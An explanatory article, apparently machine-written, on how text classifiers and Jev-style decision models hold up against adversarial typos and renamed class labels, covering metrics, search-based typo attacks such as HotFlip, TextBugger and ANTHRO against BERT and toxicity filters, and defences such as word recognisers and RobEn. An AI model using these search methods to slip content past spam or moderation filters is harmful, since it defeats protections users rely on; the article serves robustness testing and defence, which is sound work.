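# Robustness of text classifiers to adversarial typos and unfamiliar class names

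## What the two tests change, and how a loss is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of several classes. For example, a spam filter sorts e-mail into spam and legitimate mail, and a helpdesk system sends each ticket to a department. A classifier is robust if it gives the same answer when its input changes in a way that should make no difference. Misspelling the message and renaming the classes are two such changes that matter a good deal in everyday use. The new names may be words that the model has never seen as class names in training.

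The misspelling can be a natural typo, which is an accidental slip or a random imitation of one. It can also be an adversarial typo, which somebody has found by searching for misspellings that change the classifier's answer. Spammers, for example, misspell words to get past the filter while keeping the message readable, as Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) point out in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*.

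Renaming the classes does not affect the predictions of a large family of classifiers. Pruthi and colleagues define a classifier as a function from sentences to a predefined set of labels, and their film-review classifiers had two, positive and negative. Training fixes the classes of such a model, which outputs one number per class. The surrounding program attaches the word "positive" to one of these outputs, so changing the word to "favourable" changes nothing in the model. Adding a third class requires training again.

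According to *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), a decision model reads a text, a question and a set of options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass through the network, without generating text. The caller supplies the options, which serve as the classes, so the class names are part of the input. Changing a name can therefore change the answer, just as changing the text can.

### The request format of a decision model

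Jev, from TypeSafe AI, was the first commercial model of this design. It went into early access in mid-September 2026, and *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) notes that open implementations of the same interface followed within days. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the request, which holds a "state" (the text or structured data to judge) and one or more named questions. A question of the type "Choice" has up to 255 options, each with a short key and, if the caller adds one, a description. The key is the class name, which papers also call a label or an option name. The description is the definition, the sentence that tells the model what belongs in the class.

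In an example from *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a customer complains that an app crashes on startup and that he needs help today. The question is which team should handle the ticket. Jev picks technical, with probabilities of 0.03 for billing, 0.95 for technical and 0.02 for delivery. A misspelling test would keep the question but change the complaint to read "crahses on statrup". A renaming test would keep the complaint but call the technical team "Tier 2" or "B", with a definition that still describes its work correctly.

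TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists two question types besides Choice, one that returns a score on a rubric and one that returns the probability that a statement is true. Version 1.14 of Jev added a third, Box, which according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) returns the coordinates of a rectangle around a target in an image. None of these three asks the model to pick from a list of named classes, so the renaming test applies mainly to Choice. It also applies to ordinary language models, because a tester can ask them the same question. *General Decision Models* (2026) does this with a prompt that contains the state, the instructions and a line for each option in the form "name: definition", and requires a probability for every option, including zeros.

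Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, claims that the model "can't" hallucinate because the caller defines the possible outputs in advance. This prevents answers that are not on the list, but the model can still choose the wrong department. If a misspelling causes it to send the crash report to billing, the reply is still well-formed.

Azizi and colleagues treat a class's name and definition as two separate channels, either of which can point to the right class, and vary them independently. The definition seems like the part that should decide, with the name only labeling the answer, because a caller can state a rule such as "escalate when an Enterprise customer asks for a refund" only in the definition. With a name like "billing", both channels usually point to the same class, so it is easy to overlook which one the model is using.

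### Tokens and edit distance

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is typically one token, while a rare word is split into several. A misspelling can therefore turn one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones, although a human reader hardly notices. Older word-level models map every word outside their vocabulary to a single "unknown" placeholder, so most misspellings of a word have the same effect on them. A model that processes fragments or characters receives a different input for each misspelling, which gives an attacker more options. Class names are split in the same way, so an in-house abbreviation may reach a decision model in pieces.

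The edit distance between a misspelling and the original word is usually defined as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. "Dwnbeat" is at distance 1 from "downbeat", and "beuatiful" is at distance 2 from "beautiful". Some variants also count a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit, which puts "beuatiful" at distance 1. Two tests that both allow "one edit" may therefore allow different misspellings.

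Even a small edit can change a message's correct class. "Causal" and "casual" differ by one swap, which could be enough to move a message to a personnel office into another class. Pruthi and colleagues reduced this risk by restricting their attacks. The attacks swap, drop or insert letters inside a word, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, but they leave the first and last letters alone and skip very common function words and words of fewer than four letters. They also chose tasks on which one or two edits should not alter the correct answer. These restrictions still allow "causal" to become "casual", so a careful test adds a label-consistency check, in which someone reviews the altered messages and confirms that the correct class is still the same. Without this check, a classifier can be marked wrong for reading the new message correctly.

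### Calibration and answering only when confident

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right. According to AI Engineer, TypeSafe aims for about 80% of the answers to which Jev assigns a probability of 80% to be correct. The launch post describes calibration more loosely, as higher confidence meaning higher accuracy. A model can meet this weaker condition and still be badly calibrated, for example if its "90%" answers are right 70% of the time and its "60%" answers are right 50% of the time.

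The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap between the average probability and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Deußer and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. They also report the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

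In selective prediction, the software acts on answers whose probability is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes a hypothetical refund system that goes ahead only above 85% confidence. Two measures matter for such a system: coverage, which is the share of messages it answers, and accuracy on those messages. A misspelling can lower coverage without lowering accuracy. If it reduces the probability of the right team from 0.95 to 0.70, the answer stays the same, but with an 85% threshold the ticket now goes to a person.

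There is a trap in the word "confidence". Jev returns a confidence value next to the probabilities, and *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the documented formula. With K options and a top probability p, it can be written as

confidence = (K·p − 1) / (K − 1)

Confidence is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. For the crash report, which has three options and a top probability of 0.95, the confidence is 0.925. A confidence threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a top probability of 0.925 with two options, 0.90 with three and about 0.852 with 77. Adding classes therefore lowers the top probability needed to meet the same threshold.

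### Three things "out-of-domain class name" can mean

"Out-of-domain class names" can refer to any of three situations, and a classifier's performance in one is weak evidence of its performance in the others.

A class name is unseen in the strict sense if it is absent from the classifier's training data. This is hard to establish for a hosted model. *What Can't Jev Decide?* notes that Jev's training data are not public, so an outside tester can invent a string that is unlikely to appear in them but cannot show that it is absent.

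An unfamiliar class name may also come from another field. Terms such as an insurer's "subrogation" or a hospital's triage code may appear many times in the training text of a model that has mostly sorted support tickets, but the model may lack practice in using them as class names.

The remaining possibility concerns the list as a whole. Every name on it may be familiar while none fits the message, as when someone writes to a helpdesk to ask about a job. Here the interface itself causes trouble, because the probabilities cover only the options on offer. Azizi and colleagues give the formula for the open models they study, which compute a score z for each option and then normalise:

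p(option i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where τ is a constant that adjusts calibration. Only the differences between scores matter. With τ = 1, two options that score 7 and 4 get probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05, and two hopeless options that score −4 and −7 get exactly the same. Jev's internals are closed, so nobody outside can confirm that it uses this formula, but its probabilities are likewise relative to the options it was given. The common remedy is an extra option that means "none of these". Deußer and colleagues added one for CLINC150, a collection of user requests that sorts into 150 intents and deliberately includes some that belong to none.

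When a tester replaces a familiar class name with an unseen one or with jargon, the correct class stays the same, so any change of answer counts against the model. If the tester instead removes the fitting class from the list, the correct answer changes, and a model that gives the same answer as before has failed.

### Counting the loss

Suppose a classifier with two classes labels 180 of 200 test messages correctly. When the tester misspells every message once and runs the test again, 27 of the right answers become wrong and 6 of the wrong answers become right.

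| | Right after misspelling | Wrong after misspelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 153 | 27 | 180 |
| Wrong before | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 159 | 41 | 200 |

Everything a report might quote comes out of this table:

- clean accuracy = right before / all = 180/200 = 90%
- accuracy after misspelling = right after / all = 159/200 = 79.5%
- attack success rate = right answers turned wrong / right before = 27/180 = 15%
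- flip rate = changed answers / all = (27 + 6)/200 = 16.5%

So the same experiment yields a loss of 10.5 percentage points, an attack success rate of 15% and a flip rate of 16.5%. All three are correct, but a supplier who may choose among them will presumably choose the smallest. The drop in accuracy understates the damage because the 6 lucky corrections offset 6 of the 27 losses. If 20 right answers turned wrong and all 20 wrong ones turned right, accuracy would stay at 90% even though a fifth of the answers had changed. The attack success rate ignores the starting accuracy. It would also be 15% for a classifier that got 120 of the 200 right and then lost 18 of them. The flip rate doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it is easy to measure on a buyer's own unlabelled mail, but for the same reason it doesn't distinguish damage from repair. With more than two classes, it also counts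 moves from one wrong class to another.

Robust accuracy comes in when each message has several altered versions. A message counts as right only if the classifier gets every one of them right. In the notation of Pruthi and colleagues, lightly adapted, where A(x) is the set of altered versions of message x, y is its correct class and C is the classifier,

robust accuracy = average over x of min over x′ in A(x) of 1[C(x′) = y]

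The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single failure brings the minimum to 0. With one version per message, as in the table, the result is 79.5%. Many testers also require the classifier to get the original spelling right, since an attacker has no reason to alter a message that is already misclassified. This excludes the 6 messages that the classifier got right only in the altered spelling and gives 153/200 = 76.5%, which equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate (0.90 × 0.85). The same relation helps in comparing published figures. Pruthi and colleagues report that one well-chosen character edit lowered the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained on film reviews, from 90.3% to 45.8%. If the reviews it originally misclassified still count as wrong, the attack success rate is about 49%.

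Robust accuracy can only fall as the tester tries more versions of each message, so the figure means little unless we know how many versions were tried and how the tester chose them. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of versions correctly, each message has five versions, and errors are independent. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its robust accuracy is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real errors tend to cluster on difficult messages, which narrows the gap. Average accuracy suits customers' accidental typos, while robust accuracy suits an adversary who can keep trying.

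The renaming test uses the same measures, but the tester must translate every answer back to its original class before counting. If "technical" has been renamed "B", for example, then "B" is the right answer for a technical ticket. Without the translation, comparing the strings would count every ticket as a flip.

Testing a hosted model also requires a baseline, because the model may answer the same request differently the second time. The re-send rate is the share of answers that change when the tester sends identical requests again. If 4 of the 200 answers changed, the re-send rate would be 2%. A flip rate of 16.5% would be well above that baseline, while a flip rate of 3% would be only slightly above it.

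The number of classes also has to stay fixed, because a tester who renames classes and adds new ones in the same run cannot tell which change affected the answers. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) measured Jev against its run-to-run noise in this way and found that every option added to a Choice question shifted the odds between the correct class and its strongest rival by more than the noise. The distortion grew with each doubling of the number of classes.

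## From spam filters to searched misspellings, 2004 to 2022

The misspelling test began with spam. A simple spam filter of the early 2000s was a linear classifier. It stored a weight for each word in its vocabulary, added up the weights of the words in a message, and marked the message as spam if the sum passed a threshold. Suppose "refinance" has a weight of 2, "free" has a weight of 1, and the threshold is 2.5. A message with both words scores 3 and goes to the spam folder. If the sender misspells "refinance", the filter has no weight for the misspelling, so the score falls to 1 and the message reaches the inbox.

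Domingos (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data do not react to the classifier. Spammers do react, he wrote, and the only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding the filter by hand. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled the contest between spammer and filter as a game and computed the classifier that does best against the adversary's best reply. In their spam experiments, this classifier could greatly outperform one trained in the usual way.

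Their adversary knew the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic, and they also put a price on each change the attacker makes:

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the message the attacker wants to send, x is an altered version, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. If each changed word has a cost of 1, misspelling "refinance" has a cost of 1. Lowd and Meek then studied how an attacker can learn enough about an unknown classifier to construct such an attack. Later typo tests also limited how much the attacker could change and how much the attacker could find out about the classifier.

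By 2017, spam filters were no longer the only targets. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 finding by Hosseini and colleagues that trivial changes to the spacing and punctuation inside words could drastically alter the score from Perspective, a Google service that rates comments for toxicity.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translation models on errors that no adversary had chosen. They collected real spelling errors from Wikipedia edits, language learners' essays and similar sources, and replaced every word for which they had a recorded error, between 40% and 51% of the words in their test sets. They also made random errors, such as swapping one pair of neighbouring letters in every word of four or more letters. On clean text, their French-to-English model scored 42.5 in BLEU, a measure of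 overlap with a human translation. Its score fell to 17.4 with natural errors, 10.5 with swaps and 8.3 with neighbouring-key typos. These figures don't measure the effect of one typo on a classifier, because BLEU is not accuracy and nobody misspells every word. They also don't show that natural errors are milder than random ones, because the random noise changed more of the words.

Belinkov and Bisk manually examined about 40 of the natural German errors and attributed 34% to the sound of the language and 32% to omitted letters. Their random noise captured neither kind directly, and models trained only on random noise translated text with natural errors poorly. Adding random keyboard slips to test messages therefore imitates only some of the mistakes that customers make.

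### How the search works

An adversarial typo comes out of a search, which in its textbook form runs like this:

1. Remove each word from the message in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. This ranks the words by their effect.
2. Take the word at the top and write out its permitted misspellings: swap two letters, drop one, insert one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard.
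3. Run the classifier on every misspelling and keep the one that lowers the probability most.
4. Stop if the answer has changed. Otherwise move to the next word, until the edits reach the budget.

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to "technical" for the message "the app crashes on startup". Removing "crashes" lowers the probability to 0.60, and removing "startup" lowers it to 0.80, so the search starts by misspelling "crashes". If the most damaging misspelling lowers the probability only to 0.55, the classifier still predicts "technical". If two edits are allowed, the search keeps that misspelling and then tries misspellings of "startup".

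The ranking saves many runs of the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues left the first and last letters of each word unchanged. Under their rules, "crashes" has 4 possible swaps, 5 drops, about 24 neighbouring-key replacements and 156 insertions (six gaps times 26 letters, with a few duplicates). That makes about 190 misspellings of one word and about 1,900 for a message with ten such words. Trying every pair of edits in that message would take about 1.8 million runs.

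Pruthi and colleagues skipped the ranking and tried every one-character edit in the sentence until one changed the answer. For two characters, they used a greedy search that kept the single most harmful edit and then tried every edit on the remaining words. This takes about 3,600 runs for the ten-word message. The greedy search can miss a pair of edits that do little harm separately but a lot together, so the robust accuracy they report for two characters is an upper bound. The one-character figure is exact because the search covered every permitted edit.

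### Gradients and score queries

HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, replaces most of these runs with calculus. The attacker needs the model's internal parameters. Each character enters the network as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the position of that letter of the alphabet, so replacing letter a with letter b turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1. Let J be the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct class less probability. The estimated effect of the replacement is then

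change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

with both derivatives taken at the position of the letter. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield these derivatives for every position and every letter at once. A news item of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible replacements, and an attacker without gradients would have to run the classifier on each of them. The estimate is only a first-order approximation, so HotFlip follows several promising sequences of edits in parallel (a beam search) and recomputes the derivatives after every edit.

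Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a character-level classifier that sorted news items into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, and it had to produce a word outside the model's vocabulary, so "good" could not become "goad". For more than 90% of the items, the attack found a version that the model misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the model's label for a report about Soweto from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Most items needed more changes. Even when a wrong answer at 0.5 confidence was enough, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight characters in a 200-character item.

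Their comparison attack without gradients did much worse, but it only queried the classifier with random character changes. An attacker can do better by reading the classifier's scores. DeepWordBug and TextBugger, both from 2018, work without the model's parameters. *Perturbations in the Wild*, by Le, Lee and colleagues, describes such attacks as a loop that ranks the words by vulnerability, tries replacements for each, and keeps whichever most lowers the probability of the correct label. TextBugger imitates typing errors by swapping and replacing nearby characters, while the version of DeepWordBug that Le and colleagues ran substitutes characters that look alike.

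Gradients therefore make the search faster, but they cannot find a harmful one-character edit that an exhaustive search over the same edits would miss. Hiding a model behind a web interface gives little protection if the interface returns probabilities, and a decision model returns a probability for every option with each request. The operator can still limit the number of requests.

### What a changed letter does to a token

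*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) shows how a typo in a film review affects BERT internally. BERT's tokeniser has an entry for "inspire", but it splits the misspelling "inspird" into "ins", "pi" and "rd". The network then looks up a vector for each piece, learned from other words that contain it. None of these vectors carries the meaning of "inspire", so the later layers have to recover it from the combination of pieces and the surrounding sentence. They failed to do so in this review.

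Other typos leave most of a word's pieces intact. "Robustness" is already split into two pieces, "robust" and "ness", and the typo "robustnesss" only adds a third, "s". Sun and colleagues use this to explain why insertions did the least harm of the typo types they tried.

Pruthi and colleagues found the reverse. Insertions were their most damaging edits and lowered BERT's accuracy to 46.2%, compared with 54.3% for neighbouring keys, 59.2% for drops and 64.1% for swaps. The edit types rank in the same order by number of candidates, as the count for "crashes" shows. A typical insertion may well be harmless, but a search over 156 of them succeeds if even one is harmful. Sun and colleagues allowed only typos that are likely on a keyboard, which presumably left far fewer insertions to choose from.

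Typos can also mislead models that read characters instead of word pieces. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the words closest to "loral", a typo for "local", in their character-level model's internal representation were "moral" and "coral". A word-level model would instead have treated "loral" as an unknown word and lost the information.

### One or two searched characters against BERT

Pruthi and colleagues compared four film-review classifiers that take in text in different ways. Three used a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence in order, and the fourth was BERT. None had a defence. The figures are robust accuracy in percent, with all edit types allowed.

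| Input to the classifier | No edit | One character | Two characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Characters only | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

BERT had the best clean accuracy by almost ten points, but a one-character edit chosen by search dropped its accuracy well below that of the old word-level model. Choosing between the two on clean accuracy would therefore have meant using the worse one for hostile mail. With two-character edits, the attack success rate was about 73% against BERT and 49% against the word-level model, counting reviews that were misclassified from the start as still wrong.

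Pruthi and colleagues explain the order by the number of different inputs an attacker can produce, which is small for a word-level model that replaces every unknown word with the same placeholder and large for BERT. The attacker can search these inputs for one that the model misclassifies, which also explains why accuracy on two classes fell far below 50%, the level expected if the attack only destroyed information and left the model guessing.

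The effect also appeared outside film reviews. When BERT had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, changing one character lowered its accuracy on 200 pairs from 89% to 60%, and changing two lowered it to 31%. Pruthi and colleagues then built a word-recognition model that corrects the spelling before the text reaches the classifier.

### Random typos against searched ones

Much of this harm can come from the search for a damaging typo rather than from typos in general. For each message that the classifier gets right, let f be the share of permitted one-character edits that would make the answer wrong. A random edit succeeds at a rate equal to the average of f, while an exhaustive search succeeds on every message where f is above zero. Suppose there are 100 such messages with 1,900 possible edits each, and that half the messages have 19 harmful edits and the other half have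 none. A random typo in each message would make 0.5% of the answers wrong on average, and the search would make 50% wrong.

Few measured comparisons use the same number of edits. The most direct is by Sun and colleagues, who put keyboard typos into film reviews. They misspelled the word with the largest gradient (the one to which the model's loss is most sensitive), the word with the smallest gradient, or a random word. BERT's accuracy in percent was as follows.

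| Typos allowed | Largest gradient | Random word | Smallest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 74.8 | 89.0 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

One typo in the most influential word lowered accuracy by 23.9 points, and one in a random word lowered it by 6.8. (Another table in the paper gives 70.3% accuracy after one typo in the most influential word, a loss of 22.6 points.) The ratio between the two losses shrank as typos were added, and by ten typos, misspelling random words lowered accuracy more. The gradient method kept selecting words it had already misspelled, so it ran out of new ones.

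Even the "random word" column involves some search. The published algorithm picks a word at random, then tries the possible typos one after another and stops at the first that changes the answer. This explains how accuracy could fall to 39.3%, when a model that has lost all the information in a two-class task should score near 50%. Because only the choice of word was random, a truly accidental typo should lower accuracy by less than the 6.8 points. The 23.9-point drop understates the effect of a full search, because the method looks at one word at a time. The exhaustive search by Pruthi and colleagues lowered BERT's accuracy by 44.5 points with a single-character edit, also on film reviews from the Stanford collection, though with a differently trained model and different permitted edits.

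A searched typo is also largely specific to the model it was found on. Sun and colleagues tested two recurrent classifiers on the sentences they had built against BERT. With one typo allowed, the classifiers lost 6.4 and 5.9 points, compared with 22.6 for BERT. These losses were no worse than BERT's from a typo in a random word. A supplier who tests a new model on misspellings collected against another model is therefore running something closer to a random test, and the result will overstate the new model's robustness.

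Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, picked words and positions within them at random, without searching, and made between one and four edits per text. On one task, sorting questions into 50 types, a single random edit lowered the score of a large version of BERT from 90.4 to between 76.1 and 78.8, depending on the kind of edit. A misspelling from Wikipedia's list of common errors lowered it to 58.4. Across all kinds of edit, BERT lost an average of 15.8 points with one edit and 18.3 with four. ELMo, an older model that builds its word representations from characters, lost only 8.8 and 11.8 points, though it started from a lower score of 84.8.

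These numbers are hard to reconcile with those of Sun and colleagues. On film reviews, Moradi and Samwald report that BERT lost an average of 17.4 points after one unsearched edit, more than twice the loss Sun and colleagues found from a partly searched typo in a random word. In Moradi and Samwald's question task, the first edit does nearly all the harm and the next three add only 2.5 points, whereas in *Adv-BERT* each further typo in a random word does about as much harm as the one before. The two teams used different sizes of BERT, and only the larger one distinguished capital letters. Moradi and Samwald also describe their film reviews as having five classes, although a clean accuracy of 92% looks like the two-class version. None of this obviously explains the gap. It seems safe to say that searched typos hurt these models more than accidental ones, but how much harm one accidental typo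 did is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

The effect of typos also depends on the task. Sun and colleagues report that when BERT had to find the answer to a question in a passage, one typo in a random word of the question cut its share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 35.6%. Even a typo in the least influential word cut it to 41.8%. A question is short, so each word matters more. The same could be true of a one-line support ticket, although none of these studies tested that.

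In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) widened the range of errors instead of improving the search for damaging ones. They used ten ways of altering a text, including keyboard slips, missing vowels, shuffled letters, words run together, phonetic spellings and look-alike characters. Each has three strengths, which alter about 20%, 50% or 80% of the words, chosen at random. They tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more training. In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it got 90.4% right on clean text. Keyboard slips reduced this to 76.9%, 60.2% and 44.2% at the three strengths, where always giving the most common answer would score about 33%. Real human errors, taken from Wikipedia edits, reduced it to 78.4%, 65.6% and 56.3%. Phonetic spellings did little harm even at the highest strength (82.8%), but look-alike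 characters reduced accuracy to 53.1% at the lowest strength.

Attack strengths aren't comparable across kinds of error, since cutting off the last letter changes one character while a strong keyboard attack changes several in a word. Across the catalogue, Eger and Benz found that the loss rose roughly in line with the number of characters changed. Keyboard slips and natural errors both did much less damage in their toxic-comment task. The probability that the model scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one fell from 0.93 to 0.84 with the strongest keyboard slips and to 0.90 with the strongest natural errors. They guess that the model had already seen typos in training, because online comments contain plenty of them. If so, a classifier trained on a company's tidy archive may be more vulnerable to typos than one trained on its raw inbox.

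### Misspellings that people had already written

Many typos found by search look machine-made, which makes them a questionable model of what real senders write. In 2022, Le and colleagues generated all of TextBugger's variants of a handful of offensive words and found 51.6% of them on Reddit. For a list of more than 3,000 words, only 7.1% of the variants appeared in 34 million comments on news sites. Some variants also changed the meaning, as when "dumb" became "dub".

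Their alternative, ANTHRO, takes its misspellings from a collection instead of generating them by rules. Le and colleagues extracted over 600,000 altered spellings, all typed by people, from more than 18 million sentences in nine sources. They grouped the spellings by sound, so "republikan" is listed with "republican". The attack runs the usual search but chooses only from this collection. In tests on three sets of abusive comments, its success rate against BERT was between 71% and 82%, compared with 76% to 94% for TextBugger and 50% to 68% for DeepWordBug. Against RoBERTa, which distinguishes capital letters, ANTHRO reached 78% to 93% and did better than TextBugger. The often-quoted averages of 83% and 91% are for a combined attack that could also use TextBugger's edits, measured after software had tried to clean up the text. These rates can't be compared with the one-character results,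 because the published procedure keeps altering words until the classifier's answer changes.

Human judges preferred ANTHRO's versions to TextBugger's, both for keeping the original meaning and for looking as if a person had written them. The typos in such an attack come from human writing, but the attack selects the ones that mislead the classifier, and this selection did most of the harm. When Le and colleagues replaced words at random with human-written variants, the precision of Google's Perspective service fell from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of the words altered and to 0.82 with half. It fell to 0.12 when the combined attack chose the variants.

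## Defences against misspellings, from spelling correction to proofs

Many companies defend against misspellings by correcting a message's spelling before classifying it. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) argue in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* that this is not a complete solution, partly because text has no single standard form. "Labor" and "labour" are both correct, and a program that standardises dialect may remove information that a task needs. Spelling correctors also make mistakes, which an attacker can search for.

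### Correcting words before classification

Pruthi and colleagues put a small recurrent network, the word recogniser, in front of the classifier. It receives each word's first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears in between. It uses these and the surrounding words to predict the word the writer meant. They added random misspellings to film reviews and trained the recogniser to recover the original words. This training needs no class labels, so one recogniser can serve several classifiers.

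The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and marks any other word as unknown. The designer can then pass the classifier the word as typed, the neutral word "a", or the guess of a second recogniser trained on a larger collection. With the neutral word, BERT's accuracy on clean film reviews fell from 90.3% to 88.3%, but its accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% to 75.0% when the attacker searched for the most damaging one-character edit, and from 24.6% to 68.0% with two edits. Swapped letters did no harm, because the recogniser ignores the order of the inner letters.

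Replacing unknown words with a neutral word did more harm when BERT had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. Accuracy on clean text fell from 89% to 84% because the recogniser altered correctly spelled names. Passing unknown words through unchanged kept clean accuracy at 89%, and accuracy was still 84.5% against a one-character edit found by search. A helpdesk whose tickets are full of product names would probably face the same problem.

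*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a normaliser built at Meta that uses hand-written rules and needs no training. If the number of punctuation marks inside a word exceeds a threshold, it removes them and joins the letters. It also replaces look-alike characters from other alphabets with ordinary ones and restores censored spellings of words on a list of toxic terms. The team tested it on hate-speech classifiers that other researchers had already trained on several rounds of adversarial examples. Invisible characters still pushed accuracy below 15% on one test set, and the normaliser recovered up to 48.9 points. For inserted punctuation on the same set, it recovered only 6.1 points. Scores on unaltered text held steady or improved. But the rules don't correct ordinary typos such as "texht", so the normaliser can't replace a word recogniser.

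### Why the most accurate corrector was not the safest

Pruthi and colleagues found that the recogniser with the fewest errors did not give the best protection. The table shows the percentage of words each version got wrong when every longer word contained a random typo, and BERT's robust accuracy (also in per cent) against a single character edit chosen by search.

| Treatment of unknown words | Word error rate | Sensitivity | Robust accuracy |
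|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through as typed | 10.2 | 30.3 | 68.0 |
| Ask a second recogniser | 6.9 | 14.7 | 73.0 |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6 | 11.3 | 75.0 |

The neutral-word version had the highest error rate but also the best robust accuracy. For a classifier that reads whole words, the second recogniser raised robust accuracy only from 58.6% with no defence to 59.6%, while the two less accurate versions reached 63.2%.

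The explanation lies in the sensitivity column. An attacker needs only one output that misleads the classifier, so it matters how many different outputs the attacker can produce:

sensitivity = average over messages of (distinct outputs / misspellings tried)

The word "crashes" has about 190 permitted misspellings. If a recogniser turns each one into either "crashes" or "a", the attacker can give the classifier only two different inputs. If it passes unknown strings through, the attacker may have dozens, and BERT splits each into different pieces. A recogniser that always gives the same wrong output can therefore be safer than one that is usually right but otherwise unpredictable.

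Sensitivity cannot reach zero, because even a constant recogniser produces one output. That minimum is higher for swaps because a word has only a few possible swaps. The neutral version therefore scores 17.5% on swaps and 0.8% on insertions, even though only the insertions can hurt it. Sensitivity is useful for comparing recognisers under the same kind of edit, but not for comparing kinds of edit.

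### Giving similar spellings one code

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, took the idea of few outputs further. Their method, RobEn, doesn't try to recover the intended word. It replaces each word with a code that similar words share:

1. Take the 100,000 most frequent English words and link any two that a single typo could turn into the same string. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet", so they are linked.
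2. Start with every word in its own group, and merge linked groups as long as this improves a weighted sum of stability and fidelity. Stability is high when the typos of a word lead to few codes, and fidelity is high when frequent words keep separate codes.
3. Give a string that isn't on the list the code of the most frequent word it could be a typo of.
4. Replace every word with the most frequent member of its group, and train BERT on the result.

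Merging all linked words would give the greatest stability, but "at" and "about" would then share a code merely because "abet" connects them.

The codes also make it possible to measure robust accuracy exactly. If every word may contain one typo, "The movie was miserable" has about 432 million permitted misspellings, far too many to try. After encoding, only a few versions remain, and 66% of the film reviews have just one, so the tester can run the classifier on every version.

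Jones and colleagues allowed one typo in every word, with the first and last letters fixed, while Pruthi and colleagues had allowed one or two in the whole message. The table compares the defences on film reviews, with results in percent. The two clean columns differ because each team trained its own BERT.

| Defence | Clean (Pruthi) | One character | Two characters | Clean (Jones) | Typos in any words |
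|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 93.8 | 8.7 |
| Training on random typos | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 | 92.2 | 17.1 |
| Training on searched typos | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 | – | – |
| Word recogniser with "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 89.6 | 53.2 |
| RobEn | – | – | – | 83.1 | 80.7 |

RobEn's 80.7% is exact, but the other figures in the last column come from a limited search, so the true values are probably lower. Over six tasks, robust accuracy averaged 71.3% for RobEn and 35.3% for the recogniser, even though the recogniser was tested only against the limited search.

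RobEn reduced accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 76.1% on average, and from 84.6% to 69.1% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It may also give "causal" and "casual" the same code, in which case the classifier can't distinguish them.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the share of messages that attackers alter. If all errors are equally bad, the film-review figures imply that using no defence is best when that share is below about 9%, the recogniser is best between 9% and 19%, and RobEn is best above that. These thresholds assume an attacker who may misspell every word. A better search for damaging misspellings could only lower the recogniser's 53.2% accuracy under attack, and RobEn would then become the better choice at a smaller share of altered messages.

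### Training on misspelled text

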